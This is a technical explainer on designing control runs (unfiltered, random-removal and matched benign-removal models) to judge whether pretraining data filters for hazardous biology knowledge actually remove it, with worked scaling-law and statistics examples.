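# Control runs for judging pretraining data filters: unfiltered, random-removal and matched-removal models

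## Why a lower score after filtering is ambiguous

Pretraining data filtering removes text about a dangerous subject, such as making biological weapons, from a language model's training data so that the model never learns the subject. To show that a filter worked, developers usually report that the model trained on the filtered data scores lower on a test of the subject than a model trained on all the data. But a lower score can have several causes, and only one of them is that the filter kept the model from learning the subject. Control runs, which are extra models trained only for comparison, help identify the cause.

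Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's development. The developer splits a very large amount of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The loss measures how well the model predicts. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. The model also learns facts this way, because knowing some chemistry helps it predict the next word of a chemistry textbook. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that developers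 struggle to remove it later.

Some of that knowledge is dangerous. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Developers add most safeguards after pretraining, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests or by screening what users type. Anyone who has a copy of the model's parameters can switch off the screening, and can usually undo the refusals with a little further training. Adding knowledge the model never learned is harder, and this is the main attraction of filtering.

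### What a hazard filter does

A hazard filter finds and removes text about a dangerous subject from pretraining data. The filtered model is pretrained on what remains, and the unfiltered model is the same model pretrained on the data before filtering. Removing harmful text is common. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 reports on language models and sorted their harm-reduction filters into eight strategies. Much of this filtering, however, targets toxic or hateful language rather than technical knowledge.

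In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage hazard filter. They used a language model to draw up a blocklist of indicative terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and passed the filter. The rest could go on to a classifier, a small model they had trained on 198,184 labelled documents to tell threat-related text from ordinary biology and general writing.

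For the bulk of their data, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and deleted everything the blocklist flagged, 8.42% of documents. On a smaller, final portion, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents, and the blocklist plus classifier removed 4.96%. Going by the classifier, nearly half of what the blocklist caught there was harmless. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, since a hazardous document that slips through defeats the purpose. Filters can also remove single tokens and leave the rest of the document in place, as Rathi and Radford (2026) did in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

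### Why the test is a trained model

Grading a filter takes little compute if you run it on documents with correct labels and count how many hazardous ones it catches and how many harmless ones it removes by mistake. The F1 score combines the two counts into one number between 0 and 1. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this for six ways of detecting text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A large model working from written instructions scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by a much smaller fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. Running the large model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they also tried it as a second check after the small one.

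Chen and colleagues then pretrained models on the filtered data. The hazard score rose slightly with the filter that included the second check, and the small classifier did better on its own. They suspect the labelled documents were the problem. They had no real ones, so they used documents written by language models, which look different from real web pages.

A more fundamental problem with counting documents is that a classifier finds text *about* a subject, while the developer cares about text that *teaches* it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from a few stray sentences in its English training documents. Developers have to train a model to find out whether the text a filter missed is enough to teach the subject, and Casper and colleagues note that bad curation may not become apparent until the end of a long training run.

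### Proxy tests and the three scores

Researchers avoid publishing test questions on how to build weapons, so they use stand-ins. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) and that cost over $200,000 to assemble. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels: harmless facts, such as that mitochondria power the cell; forbidden knowledge, such as a recipe for smallpox; and a level in between. WMDP covers the middle level, which consists of precursors, neighbours or components of the forbidden knowledge, such as reverse genetics (reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence). *The WMDP Benchmark* reports 4,157 questions, while *ICCU* (2026), a later work that uses the benchmark, reports 3,668: 1,273 in biology,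 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows well enough to help.

With four options per question, guessing scores 25% on average (the chance level), but a model can beat that without any knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, and they had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50%. They therefore added two stricter versions of the test. One drops every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The other hides the list of options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own.

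A second kind of proxy replaces the dangerous subject with a different one. Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, and they lacked the resources to train any large enough to show real dangerous abilities. Medicine is rich in facts, and even modest models learn some of it from educational web text. But unfiltered models below 1.8 billion parameters did so badly on medical exams that the exams could not show whether filtering had any effect. Filtering cannot lower a score that is already near chance, so any proxy test is limited in what it can show about a small or briefly trained model.

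Studies of pretraining filters often report three kinds of score. The hazard score measures performance on the knowledge that the filter targets, or on a harmless stand-in for it. The near-domain score measures performance on the closest harmless knowledge, and the far-domain score measures performance on unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues took near-domain and far-domain questions from MMLU, an exam of roughly 14,000 questions on 57 subjects. High-school and college biology were the near domain, and 53 subjects outside biology were part of the far domain. They left MMLU's virology questions out of both because these overlap with WMDP. Rathi and Radford used biology as the near domain for medicine. They call it a canary because its score should fall first if the filter removes too much.

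### Five explanations of a lower hazard score

Suppose that the filtered model scores lower on WMDP than the unfiltered model. Any of the following could be at work, alone or together.

- The hazardous text is gone. A model that never met a paper on reconstructing viruses gets the question about that method wrong.
- There is less text of every kind. A developer throws out a tenth of the corpus, stops training a tenth sooner, and the model knows a little less about viruses and tax law alike.
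- The harmless neighbourhood of the subject went too. The filter discards a nursing textbook because "pathogen" appears on every page, and the model loses the basic microbiology from which it could have worked out the answer.
- The whole model is weaker. The developer fills the gap with badly written web pages, and the model comes out worse at any exam question, whatever the subject.
- Two training runs differ by luck. The same recipe with different random starting values gives a score one point lower.

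The developer wants to claim only the first of these. The targeted effect is the part of the drop in score that the first accounts for.

Experiments have shown that filtering can also harm neighbouring knowledge. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as its proxy and removed the most medical documents until a fifth of the tokens were gone. It measured the loss on the correct answers to exam questions, relative to an unfiltered model. Across four model sizes, filtering alone raised this loss by 1.24 to 1.39 on medicine and by 0.30 to 0.49 on biology, while the loss on general subjects hardly changed (between −0.10 and +0.03). The increase on biology was therefore between a quarter and just over a third of the increase on medicine, although the filter did not target biology. The filtered and unfiltered models trained for the same number of steps, so shorter training cannot be the cause.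 Because medical questions draw on biology, some of the increase on medicine may also come from lost biology knowledge.

Chen and colleagues saw the same tendency, and say that an overly aggressive filter hurts chemistry and biology most. At the setting they chose, scores in these subjects did not drop significantly.

Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens that their filter removed, and found that more aggressive settings lowered performance on medicine and everything else. Filtering does not always cause this general weakness. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's at every size. They had also set a margin of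 0.02 within which they would treat two models as equal, and tested against it. This is much stronger evidence of no damage than a non-significant result, which may only mean that the test was too small to detect a difference.

Luck is the explanation for a lower score that researchers check least. A model that guesses on 1,273 four-option questions will score 25% on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so small gaps near the chance level mean little. Scores also vary during training, so *TBDFiltering* (2026), a study of data selection, averaged accuracy over the last ten saved copies of each model. This smooths out variation at the end of a single run, but to measure how much scores differ between complete runs, the developer has to train the model again.

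### The counterfactual question

In a data ablation, dataset builders train one model on changed data and another on unchanged data, with everything else equal. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an open pretraining corpus, presents this as a way to isolate the effect of a single curation decision. Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one is a data ablation, and it shows what happens when the filter is applied. But a hazard filter removes harmless text that resembles hazardous text as well as the hazardous text itself, and it also shrinks the corpus and changes the mixture of what remains. The ablation measures the combined effect of all these changes.

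To separate the effect of losing hazardous text from the effect of losing text in general, a developer has to ask what the hazard score would have been if they had removed the same amount of other text. Suppose a filter removes 8% of the tokens and the hazard score falls from 50% to 35%. If a model trained without a different 8% also scores 35%, the missing hazardous text explains none of the fall, whereas if that model scores 50%, the quantity of missing text explains none of it.

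The type of control depends on which other text the developer removes. Removing tokens at random from the whole corpus gives the random-removal control. Removing harmless text on the same topic gives the matched benign-removal control, which is a harder test for the filter to pass because the comparison model has lost some of the same background knowledge. The table lists each comparison with the explanation it addresses. It also includes far-domain tests and repeat runs, which are additional measurements rather than separate kinds of control.

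| Comparison with the filtered model | Explanation it addresses |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | Shows whether the score fell at all; with equal training length, also rules out shorter training |
| Random-removal control | Less text of every kind |
| Matched benign-removal control | Loss of the harmless neighbourhood |
| Far-domain scores of all the models | A weaker model overall |
| Repeat runs with new random starting values | Luck |

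The table has no separate row for the loss of the hazardous text. A developer supports that explanation by showing that the other four cannot account for the whole drop in score.

The cause of a lower score matters even if the dangerous knowledge is gone. If the model had too little training, the developer can close the gap by training for longer, but if it lost microbiology knowledge, every honest user is worse off. The cause also matters when comparing studies. Casper and colleagues observe that filtering cut knowledge related to biological weapons in some work but did little in a trial on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. They add that precise comparison is difficult because developers often omit details such as how much data they removed.

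### Two meanings of "random baseline"

Some papers use "random baseline" to mean the chance level. Chen and colleagues report that filtering cut accuracy on WMDP by 33% relative to a random baseline. The raw score fell 2.9 points, from 33.7% for the unfiltered model to 30.8% for the filtered one. Subtracting the 25% that guessing would earn leaves 8.7 and 5.8 points, which is a drop of a third. The fall is much larger than the 0.4-point error that Chen and colleagues attach to each score, but the unfiltered model had little accuracy above chance to lose.

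Chen and colleagues' baseline is just the number 25%, which doesn't come from a trained model. Research on data selection uses the word "baseline" differently. In *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), the "Random" baseline is training on randomly picked documents, which makes it similar to the random-removal control.

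## The unfiltered model and the token budget

A developer compares every other model with the unfiltered one, so a mistake in building it spoils all the comparisons. Ideally, the filtered and unfiltered models differ only in the text that the filter removed. But the developer must decide what to do with the training steps that the removed text would have filled.

### What must match

Both models need the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers and number of parameters. Glarou and Jaggi kept it identical within each of their four model sizes, and O'Brien and colleagues gave all their models the 6.9-billion-parameter design of Pythia, an older open model. The hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, must match too, including the batch size (how many tokens the model processes between updates) and the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters).

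If the two runs differ in length, the learning rate schedule can distort the comparison. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so that the last updates are small. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that models were noticeably worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. Suppose a developer removes 20% of the tokens, keeps the original schedule and stops when the data run out. The schedule is then exactly 25% longer than the run, since 1/0.8 = 1.25. The filtered model may lose some quality because its learning rate never reached the low final values, and the developer could mistake this for an effect of the missing text.

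Both models also need the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. With different tokenizers, a million tokens would be a different amount of text for each model, and their average losses per token would not be comparable.

The source pool is the set of documents developers have before hazard filtering. They typically build it by gathering web pages, deleting duplicates and discarding low-quality pages. If they rebuild the pool between the two runs, with a newer crawl or a stricter duplicate check, the models' training data will differ in more than hazardous text. The safest approach is to freeze the pool and apply the hazard filter last.

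The number of steps should also match, unless the developer deliberately shortens one run, and the models should be tested in the same way. Glarou and Jaggi measured exam-question performance on four copies saved during the last tenth of training, and subtracted the unfiltered model's result at the same step from each.

Starting both models from the same random values takes no extra compute, but it doesn't remove chance differences between them, because they read different documents almost from the beginning and their parameters soon drift apart. Developers often can't afford the repeat runs that would show how large the drift is. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each of their models once. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, once because of the cost.

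### Three ways to handle the gap

Suppose the unfiltered model trains on *n* tokens and the filter removes a share *r* of them. The developer has three options.

- Shorten the run. The model trains on the (1 − *r*)*n* tokens that are left, and stops sooner.
- Backfill. The developer draws new text from the pool, puts it through the same hazard filter, and adds enough to bring the total back to *n*.
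- Repeat. There is no new text to draw, so the model reads some of the remaining text a second time.

Shortening the run and backfilling each change something besides the hazardous text. A shortened run gives the model the same amount of surviving text as the unfiltered model had, but fewer tokens in total. Backfilling keeps the total the same but multiplies the amount of surviving text by 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the fraction of tokens removed. That is 9% more when the filter removes 8.4% of the tokens, and 25% more when it removes 20%.

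The choice also decides what a random-removal control measures. Take backfilling first, and assume that the pool is much larger than *n*.

1. The developer builds the unfiltered dataset by drawing documents at random from the pool until they have *n* tokens.
2. For the random-removal control, they start with such a dataset and delete a share *r* at random. The deletion ignores the content of the documents, so the remaining documents are still a random sample of the pool.
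3. They backfill by drawing *rn* more tokens from the pool at random.
4. The result is a random sample of *n* tokens from the pool, which is how they made the unfiltered dataset in the first place.

The random-removal model is therefore equivalent, on average, to the unfiltered model. Their scores will differ because their samples and random starting values differ, but the expected difference is zero. If the score of a single run has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of √2 σ, or about 1.4σ. The control is in effect a repeat of the unfiltered run, so it helps the developer judge how much scores vary by chance. It can't measure the effect of lost volume, because it has lost none.

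If the developer shortens the runs instead, the random-removal control becomes an unfiltered model trained on (1 − *r*)*n* tokens. The fall in hazard score then splits into two parts:

unfiltered − filtered = (unfiltered − random-removal) + (random-removal − filtered)

The difference between the unfiltered and filtered models has two parts. The first is the effect of the amount of training text. The second is the effect of which text the filter removed, when the amount is held equal. This second part still combines the effect of removing hazardous text with the effect of removing any harmless text the filter took with it.

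If the remaining documents are repeated to fill the token budget, the random-removal model trains for the full number of steps but sees fewer distinct documents. Comparing it with the unfiltered model then measures the effect of training on repeated text instead of new text. This effect is probably small when little data is removed. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) for the finding that repetition brings diminishing returns after about four epochs, or passes through the data. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues made only slightly more than one pass.

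| How the developer handles the gap | Tokens the filtered model reads | What the random-removal control is |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten | (1 − *r*)*n*, all distinct | An unfiltered model with a shorter run; measures volume |
| Backfill from the same pool | *n*, all distinct | On average the unfiltered model again; measures luck |
| Repeat | *n*, of which *rn* are repeats | An unfiltered model with some repeated text; measures repetition |

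Training both models for the same number of steps is the better default for a developer who will use all of a fixed compute budget whether or not they filter, because the comparison then resembles the choice they face. The protein-model study by Maiwald and colleagues also held the training budget fixed. A shortened run is the right comparison if the developer would train the filtered model for less time. It also helps find damage to the model's performance on other subjects, since extra training on the surviving text can't hide it.

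### How much lost volume costs

Before paying for a control that measures volume, a developer can estimate the effect from published scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the length of its training. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted theirs to more than 400 models with between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

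Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more tokens. The other letters are constants that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated from their runs. The loss is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

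Shortening the run leaves *E* and the second term alone, so only the third term changes. The loss rises by

(*B*/*D*^β) × [(1 − *r*)^(−β) − 1]

For example, O'Brien and colleagues trained on 550 billion tokens and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. With the scaling law's constants, *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.28, *D*^β is about 1,938, and the third term, *B*/*D*^β, is 0.212. Removing 8.4% of the tokens multiplies this term by 0.916^(−0.28) = 1.025, which adds 0.0053 nats. Removing 20% multiplies it by 1.064 and adds 0.0137 nats.

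These figures are probably too high. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found a more precise β of 0.2849 in comments in the 2022 paper's source file. They calculate that rounding it to 0.28 inflates the third term by about 13% for a run of 100 billion tokens. The program that estimated the constants had also stopped before reaching the best fit, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart, dropped five outliers and fitted the formula again.

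Two other papers supply constants. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the data that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* fits the formula to 54 runs on C4, a different web corpus. The table gives the rise in loss for a run of 550 billion tokens under each set of constants.

| Source of the constants | *B* | β | Rise for 8.4% removed | Rise for 20% removed |
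|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.0053 | 0.0137 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded β | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.0047 | 0.0122 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2,085 | 0.3658 | 0.0035 | 0.0090 |
| *On the origin of neural scaling laws* | 2,144 | 0.3672 | 0.0034 | 0.0089 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1,488 | 0.3527 | 0.0034 | 0.0088 |

The three later fits agree closely, although one uses a different corpus. They give an effect of about 0.0035 nats for 8.4% and 0.009 for 20%, roughly two thirds of what the printed constants give. Both are tiny compared with the total loss of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which is about 2.1 by the formula. A rise of 0.0035 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about a third of a percent less probability.

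The formula's single β for all model sizes is a simplification, since *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fits a separate curve for each size and finds values of β from about 0.3 to 0.6. In the same paper, two standard machine-learning methods roughly halve the formula's prediction error. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits the formula to small runs and finds that it poorly predicts larger ones, which used up to 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. This matters little here, because a run of 550 billion tokens is only just beyond the range of the original data, but it would matter for a run of tens of trillions. However, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, support fitting the full formula. They found that the more popular shortcut, which fits parabolas to the losses of models trained with equal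 compute, gives biased answers even on noise-free data, and that the full formula mostly avoids the bias.

The 8.42% is also a share of documents rather than tokens. The blocklist flagged any document with at least two listed terms, and longer documents are more likely to contain them, so the share of tokens may well be higher. The 20% column gives an idea of the effect in that case.

A larger gap in the argument is that the formula predicts average loss on all text, whereas the developer cares about the hazard score. Removing 8.4% of the data at random also removes about 8.4% of the documents on reconstructing viruses. If a fact appears only a handful of times in the full data, the model might then fail to learn it, and the average loss would hardly change. The small estimates make reduced data volume an unlikely explanation for a large fall in hazard score, but they can't rule it out for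 rare knowledge.

Volume also matters more in small experiments. Glarou and Jaggi trained with about 20 tokens per parameter, so their largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters, was trained on about 20.6 billion tokens. According to the formula, shortening that run by 20% would raise the loss by about 0.03 nats, with either the unrounded constants or those of Besiroglu and colleagues. That is around three times the effect at 550 billion tokens. Developers usually test filters on small models first, and a shortened pilot run overstates how much volume will matter in the final run.

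### What to backfill with

The argument that a backfilled random-removal model equals the unfiltered model depends on drawing the new text from the same pool. A developer who has used up that pool may be tempted to loosen the quality filters and add text that was previously rejected. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* shows how loosely filtered text affects a model, although Mohri and colleagues studied filters for quality rather than hazards.

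The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. One filter removed non-English pages and kept 28.2% of the tokens. The mildest, which only required a page to contain common English words, kept 50.4%. The strictest followed the full recipe for a well-known training set and kept 2.1%. They then trained models of increasing size, for increasing numbers of steps, on the unfiltered sample and each filtered version, and measured the loss on three other collections of text.

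The raw sample gave the worst loss of the six datasets with little compute and the best with a lot. This reversal needed both a large model and a long run. The raw sample beat all five filtered versions for models with at least 330 million parameters, but the 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better on it than on the four milder filtered versions. The reversal also came later for larger samples. Before a billion-parameter model did better on the raw sample than on a standard filtered version, it had to read a 670-million-token sample about once, a 2-billion-token sample about three times, and a 10-billion-token sample about ten times.

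Mohri and colleagues estimate that for all of Common Crawl, some 240 trillion tokens, the reversal would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations. They put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10^26, about 2,000 times less. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so the figure is very rough, but even with a large error, loosely filtered text would still make a model worse at the amount of compute developers use today.

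So a developer with a fixed budget who backfills with rejected text will probably get a model that is slightly worse at everything, including the hazard test. Its hazard score would then fall for reasons unrelated to the removal of hazardous text. The harm should be smaller than in these experiments, because a backfill replaces only a tenth or a fifth of the data, whereas most of the raw sample was text that the filters would reject.

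Mohri and colleagues added pages with the words in shuffled order to the raw sample, in amounts up to eight times its size. These pages hurt the smallest models, but the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with them than without them, except at the largest amount. A backfill that looks harmful in a pilot run may therefore be harmless, or even helpful, in a large model that trains for long enough.

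If the developer has to backfill with different, looser text, they should give the random-removal control the same kind of backfill. That control is then no longer a copy of the unfiltered model. It measures the effect of replacing ordinary text with looser text, which the developer can subtract from the drop in the filtered model's score.

### A backfilled pair at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues trained their models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data, and used backfilling to give both the same number of examples. They started the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool so that enough examples remained after filtering. This rules out shorter training as an explanation for differences between the models, provided that examples are about the same length in both datasets. If examples are whole documents and the filter tends to remove long ones, the filtered model could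 still train on fewer tokens.

They report most results as a relative score. For multiple-choice tests it is

score = (accuracy with filtering − chance) / (accuracy without filtering − chance)

A score of 1 means that filtering did not change accuracy, and 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing. On WMDP the score is (30.8 − 25)/(33.7 − 25) = 0.67, which corresponds to the 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues report.

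The fall is only 8.6% of the original 33.7%. Subtracting chance raises the percentage because the fall is then divided by a smaller number. If the unfiltered model had scored 50%, as O'Brien and colleagues' model did on the biology questions, the same 2.9-point fall would have been a reduction of only 12% after subtracting chance. Relative reductions are therefore hard to compare between studies unless the unfiltered models score about the same.

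The result also depends on 25% being the right floor. A model can gain points through tricks that need no knowledge of weapons, such as choosing the longest answer. If such tricks alone would bring this model to 28%, then only 5.7 points of the unfiltered score came from knowledge, and the filter removed 2.9 of them, a 51% reduction. So the true reduction in knowledge could be larger than 33%.

Chen and colleagues do not explain what the error of ±0.4 points on each accuracy measures. If the two errors are independent standard errors, the reduction is 33% with a standard error of 5 to 6 points, and the fall in accuracy is about five times its standard error. Sampling error on about 3,700 questions would be nearer 0.8 points, so the ±0.4 probably comes from something else, such as an average over several runs. If it leaves out variation between training runs, the fall could still be due to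 luck.

For prose and computer code they used a different formula:

score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a score below 1 means that filtering made predictions worse. The score barely changes with training volume. With the printed constants, shortening a run of 550 billion tokens by 20% raises the loss by 0.014 nats, which lowers the score from 1 to 0.986. If a developer shortened the filtered run and saw no clear change in the prose score, the lower volume may still have affected the hazard score. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the number of examples equal.

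Their comparison leaves several explanations open. One is that the filter also removed harmless related knowledge that WMDP questions depend on. They found no significant drop on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, but those cover general science, and WMDP questions may need more specialised knowledge. Another is their choice of filter setting. They trained models at several classifier thresholds and report the 33% at one of them, 0.939. If they chose that threshold because the hazard score fell furthest there, some of the fall may be luck.

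They trained neither a random-removal control nor a matched benign-removal control. Because they backfilled from a larger pool, a random-removal model would have been just another unfiltered model, useful only for measuring random variation between training runs. A matched benign-removal model would have addressed the larger uncertainty, which is how much of the 2.9 points came from losing harmless chemistry and biology text.

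### Equal steps in DETER

Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical text, a fifth of the tokens, and trained for the same number of steps as without filtering, so their results show how the freed steps affect a model. They used this filtering as the baseline for another method, which trains a model against a subject during pretraining to make the knowledge harder to restore. Their largest filtered model differed from the unfiltered model as follows.

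| What they measured | Change in loss |
|---|---|
| General web text | −0.02 |
| Correct answers to biology questions | +0.44 |
| Correct answers to medical questions | +1.27 |

The last two rows give the loss per token of the correct answer when the prompt contains the question without any options. A rise of 1.27 nats means the filtered model typically gives each token of a correct medical answer about 3.6 times less probability (*e*^1.27 ≈ 3.6). For biology the factor is about 1.5.

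The general loss fell, so the filtered model predicted general web text slightly better, probably because filtering freed training steps for other subjects. A fifth of the unfiltered model's training was on text that the filter would have removed. The filtered model used those steps for the remaining subjects, so it trained on 25% more text about them. According to the scaling law, going from 16.5 to 20.6 billion tokens should lower the loss by about 0.03 if the removed text taught the unfiltered model nothing about the rest. The actual improvement was 0.02. The gap might mean that medical text had helped a little with other subjects, but rounding and the roughness of the formula could also explain it.

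Glarou and Jaggi also defined "general" text in a way that favours the filtered model. They used held-out web pages that the filtering classifier would have kept, which is the kind of page the filtered model had trained on. This measure excludes the many harmless pages that the filter removed. Glarou and Jaggi set the filter to miss as little medical text as possible, and on test documents it caught 99% of the medical ones, but only 45% of what it removed was medical. Their definition of medicine left out public health, psychiatry and pregnancy, so the filter probably removed pages on these subjects too. A model could get much worse at them without any rise in the general loss. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the filter and the measure may share blind spots, so they also tested on outside collections and exams. On general exam questions, the largest filtered model had a loss 0.03 higher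 than the unfiltered model's, even though it had done better on the general web text.

Even if the filtered run had been shortened, the lost training volume would have explained little of the rise in loss on medical questions. Filtering raised the largest model's loss on held-out medical papers by 0.21 nats, whereas a 20% shorter run at this size would raise loss by an estimated 0.03 nats, about a seventh as much. Loss on these papers is more comparable with the loss the scaling law predicts than loss on exam answers is.

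The rise on biology questions is harder to interpret. The filtered model did worse even though it trained more on the biology pages the filter kept. The filter may have removed other biology pages by mistake, or the medical pages may have taught biology that the remaining pages did not cover. More unfiltered runs of any length would not settle this, because the unfiltered model always trains on both kinds of page.

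## Removing the same number of tokens at random

A random-removal control is only useful if the random deletion matches the hazard filter's in size and the developer treats both runs alike.

### Building the control

1. The developer runs the hazard filter and counts the tokens it removes, using the tokenizer of the model they will train. They keep a separate count for each stage of training.
2. Within each stage, they shuffle the documents and delete from the top of the list until the deleted tokens add up to that stage's count.
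3. They treat the gap exactly as in the filtered run. If that run is shorter, so is this one, and if it backfills, this one backfills from the same place. With backfill from the original pool, the control is only a repeat of the unfiltered run.
4. They repeat the deletion with new shuffles and train a model on each result.

Developers can easily match the number of documents instead of tokens by mistake, because many filters delete whole documents and papers often report removals that way. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents averaging 800 tokens, or 80 million tokens. The filter deletes 1,000 hazardous documents of 2,000 tokens each, which is 2 million tokens or 2.5% of the corpus. A developer who then deletes 1,000 random documents removes only about 0.8 million tokens, or 1%, and would need to delete about 2,500 to match the filter. The control therefore keeps 1.2 million more tokens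 than the filtered model, and if the runs are shortened, some of the harm from training on less data will look like success of the filter.

Counting the removed tokens separately for each training stage matters when the filter removes a larger share of one stage than of another. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructive and specialised text. Their weaker filter deleted 8.42% of documents from the first stage and 4.96% from the second. If those documents held the same shares of the tokens, the filter removed 42.1 billion and 2.5 billion tokens. A single random draw of the same total from all 550 billion tokens would take about 4.1 billion from the second stage, about 1.6 times as much as the filter did, so the control would lose too much of the specialised text.

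Rathi and Radford found that starting a filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective than running it from the start.

In the short stage of that weaker run, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the deleted documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of scientific text about the same. A control for that run would need the same replacements. It would then be trained on more harmless science than the unfiltered model, so the unfiltered model alone could not be used to measure how that extra science affects the hazard score.

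The developer must also decide whether the random draw can remove hazardous documents. If it can, the control for a filter that removed 20% of the tokens also loses about 20% of the hazardous text, as a shorter run on ordinary data would. If the developer protects the documents the filter flagged and deletes only from the rest, the flagged text's share of the corpus rises from 20% to 25%. That control may do better on the hazard test than the unfiltered model, which would make the filter look stronger than it is. An unrestricted draw is the better default for measuring the effect of lost volume.

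### How many random draws

Each control model should get its own random deletion and its own random starting weights, so that the spread of scores reflects both sources of randomness. Suppose the hazard scores of *k* control models have a standard deviation of σ. If the filtered model's score varies by the same amount, the difference between that score and the controls' average has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + 1/*k*).

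The developer has to estimate σ from the same few scores, so the estimate is poor. By the usual test (a *t*-test at the 5% level), the filtered model must score about 5 estimated standard deviations below the average of three controls for luck to be an unlikely explanation. With five controls, about 3 standard deviations are enough. If three controls score 49%, 50% and 51%, the estimated standard deviation is one point, and the filtered model has to score 45% or lower. A fall from 50% to 35% would be well past that threshold, but a fall of 3 points would not reach it.

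### Random removal within groups

Random removal mostly takes the most common kind of text in the corpus, usually ordinary web pages, but hazardous technical text is more likely to be in scientific papers. Suppose a corpus has 90 billion tokens of web pages and 10 billion tokens of papers, and the filter removes 2 billion tokens, three quarters of them from papers. Removing 2 billion tokens at random would take about a tenth of them from papers.

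| What removes the text | Web pages lost | Papers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard filter | 0.5 billion (0.6%) | 1.5 billion (15%) |
| Random draw from the whole corpus | 1.8 billion (2%) | 0.2 billion (2%) |
| Random draw within each source | 0.5 billion (0.6%) | 1.5 billion (15%) |

The filtered model's training data has lost 15% of its papers, and the ordinary control's only 2%. The filtered model may therefore be worse at reading scientific prose on any subject, which could lower its score on a test written by scientists. Comparing it with the ordinary control would not show whether this happened. A second control can remove text at random within each source, in the same amounts as the filter. It loses as many papers as the filtered model, but on subjects like astronomy and economics as well as viruses, so comparing the two separates the effect of losing scientific writing from the effect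 of losing hazardous content.

To build this stricter control, the developer groups the documents by source, length and quality score, counts the tokens the filter removed from each group, and removes that many at random from the same group. The developer matches on length because long documents give the model practice in using information from many paragraphs back, and on quality because it affects how well the model predicts text of every kind.

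The method fails when the filter removes most of a group. Suppose the filter deletes 90% of an archive of virology papers. Deleting a random 90% of that archive would also remove about 90% of the hazardous papers, so the control's hazard score would fall almost as far as the filtered model's, and a working filter would look useless. Drawing only from papers the filter kept doesn't help, because they contain only one token for every nine that must be removed. A draw from kept documents can match the filter only in groups where it removed no more than half the tokens. The developer has to merge other groups into wider ones, such as all scientific archives.

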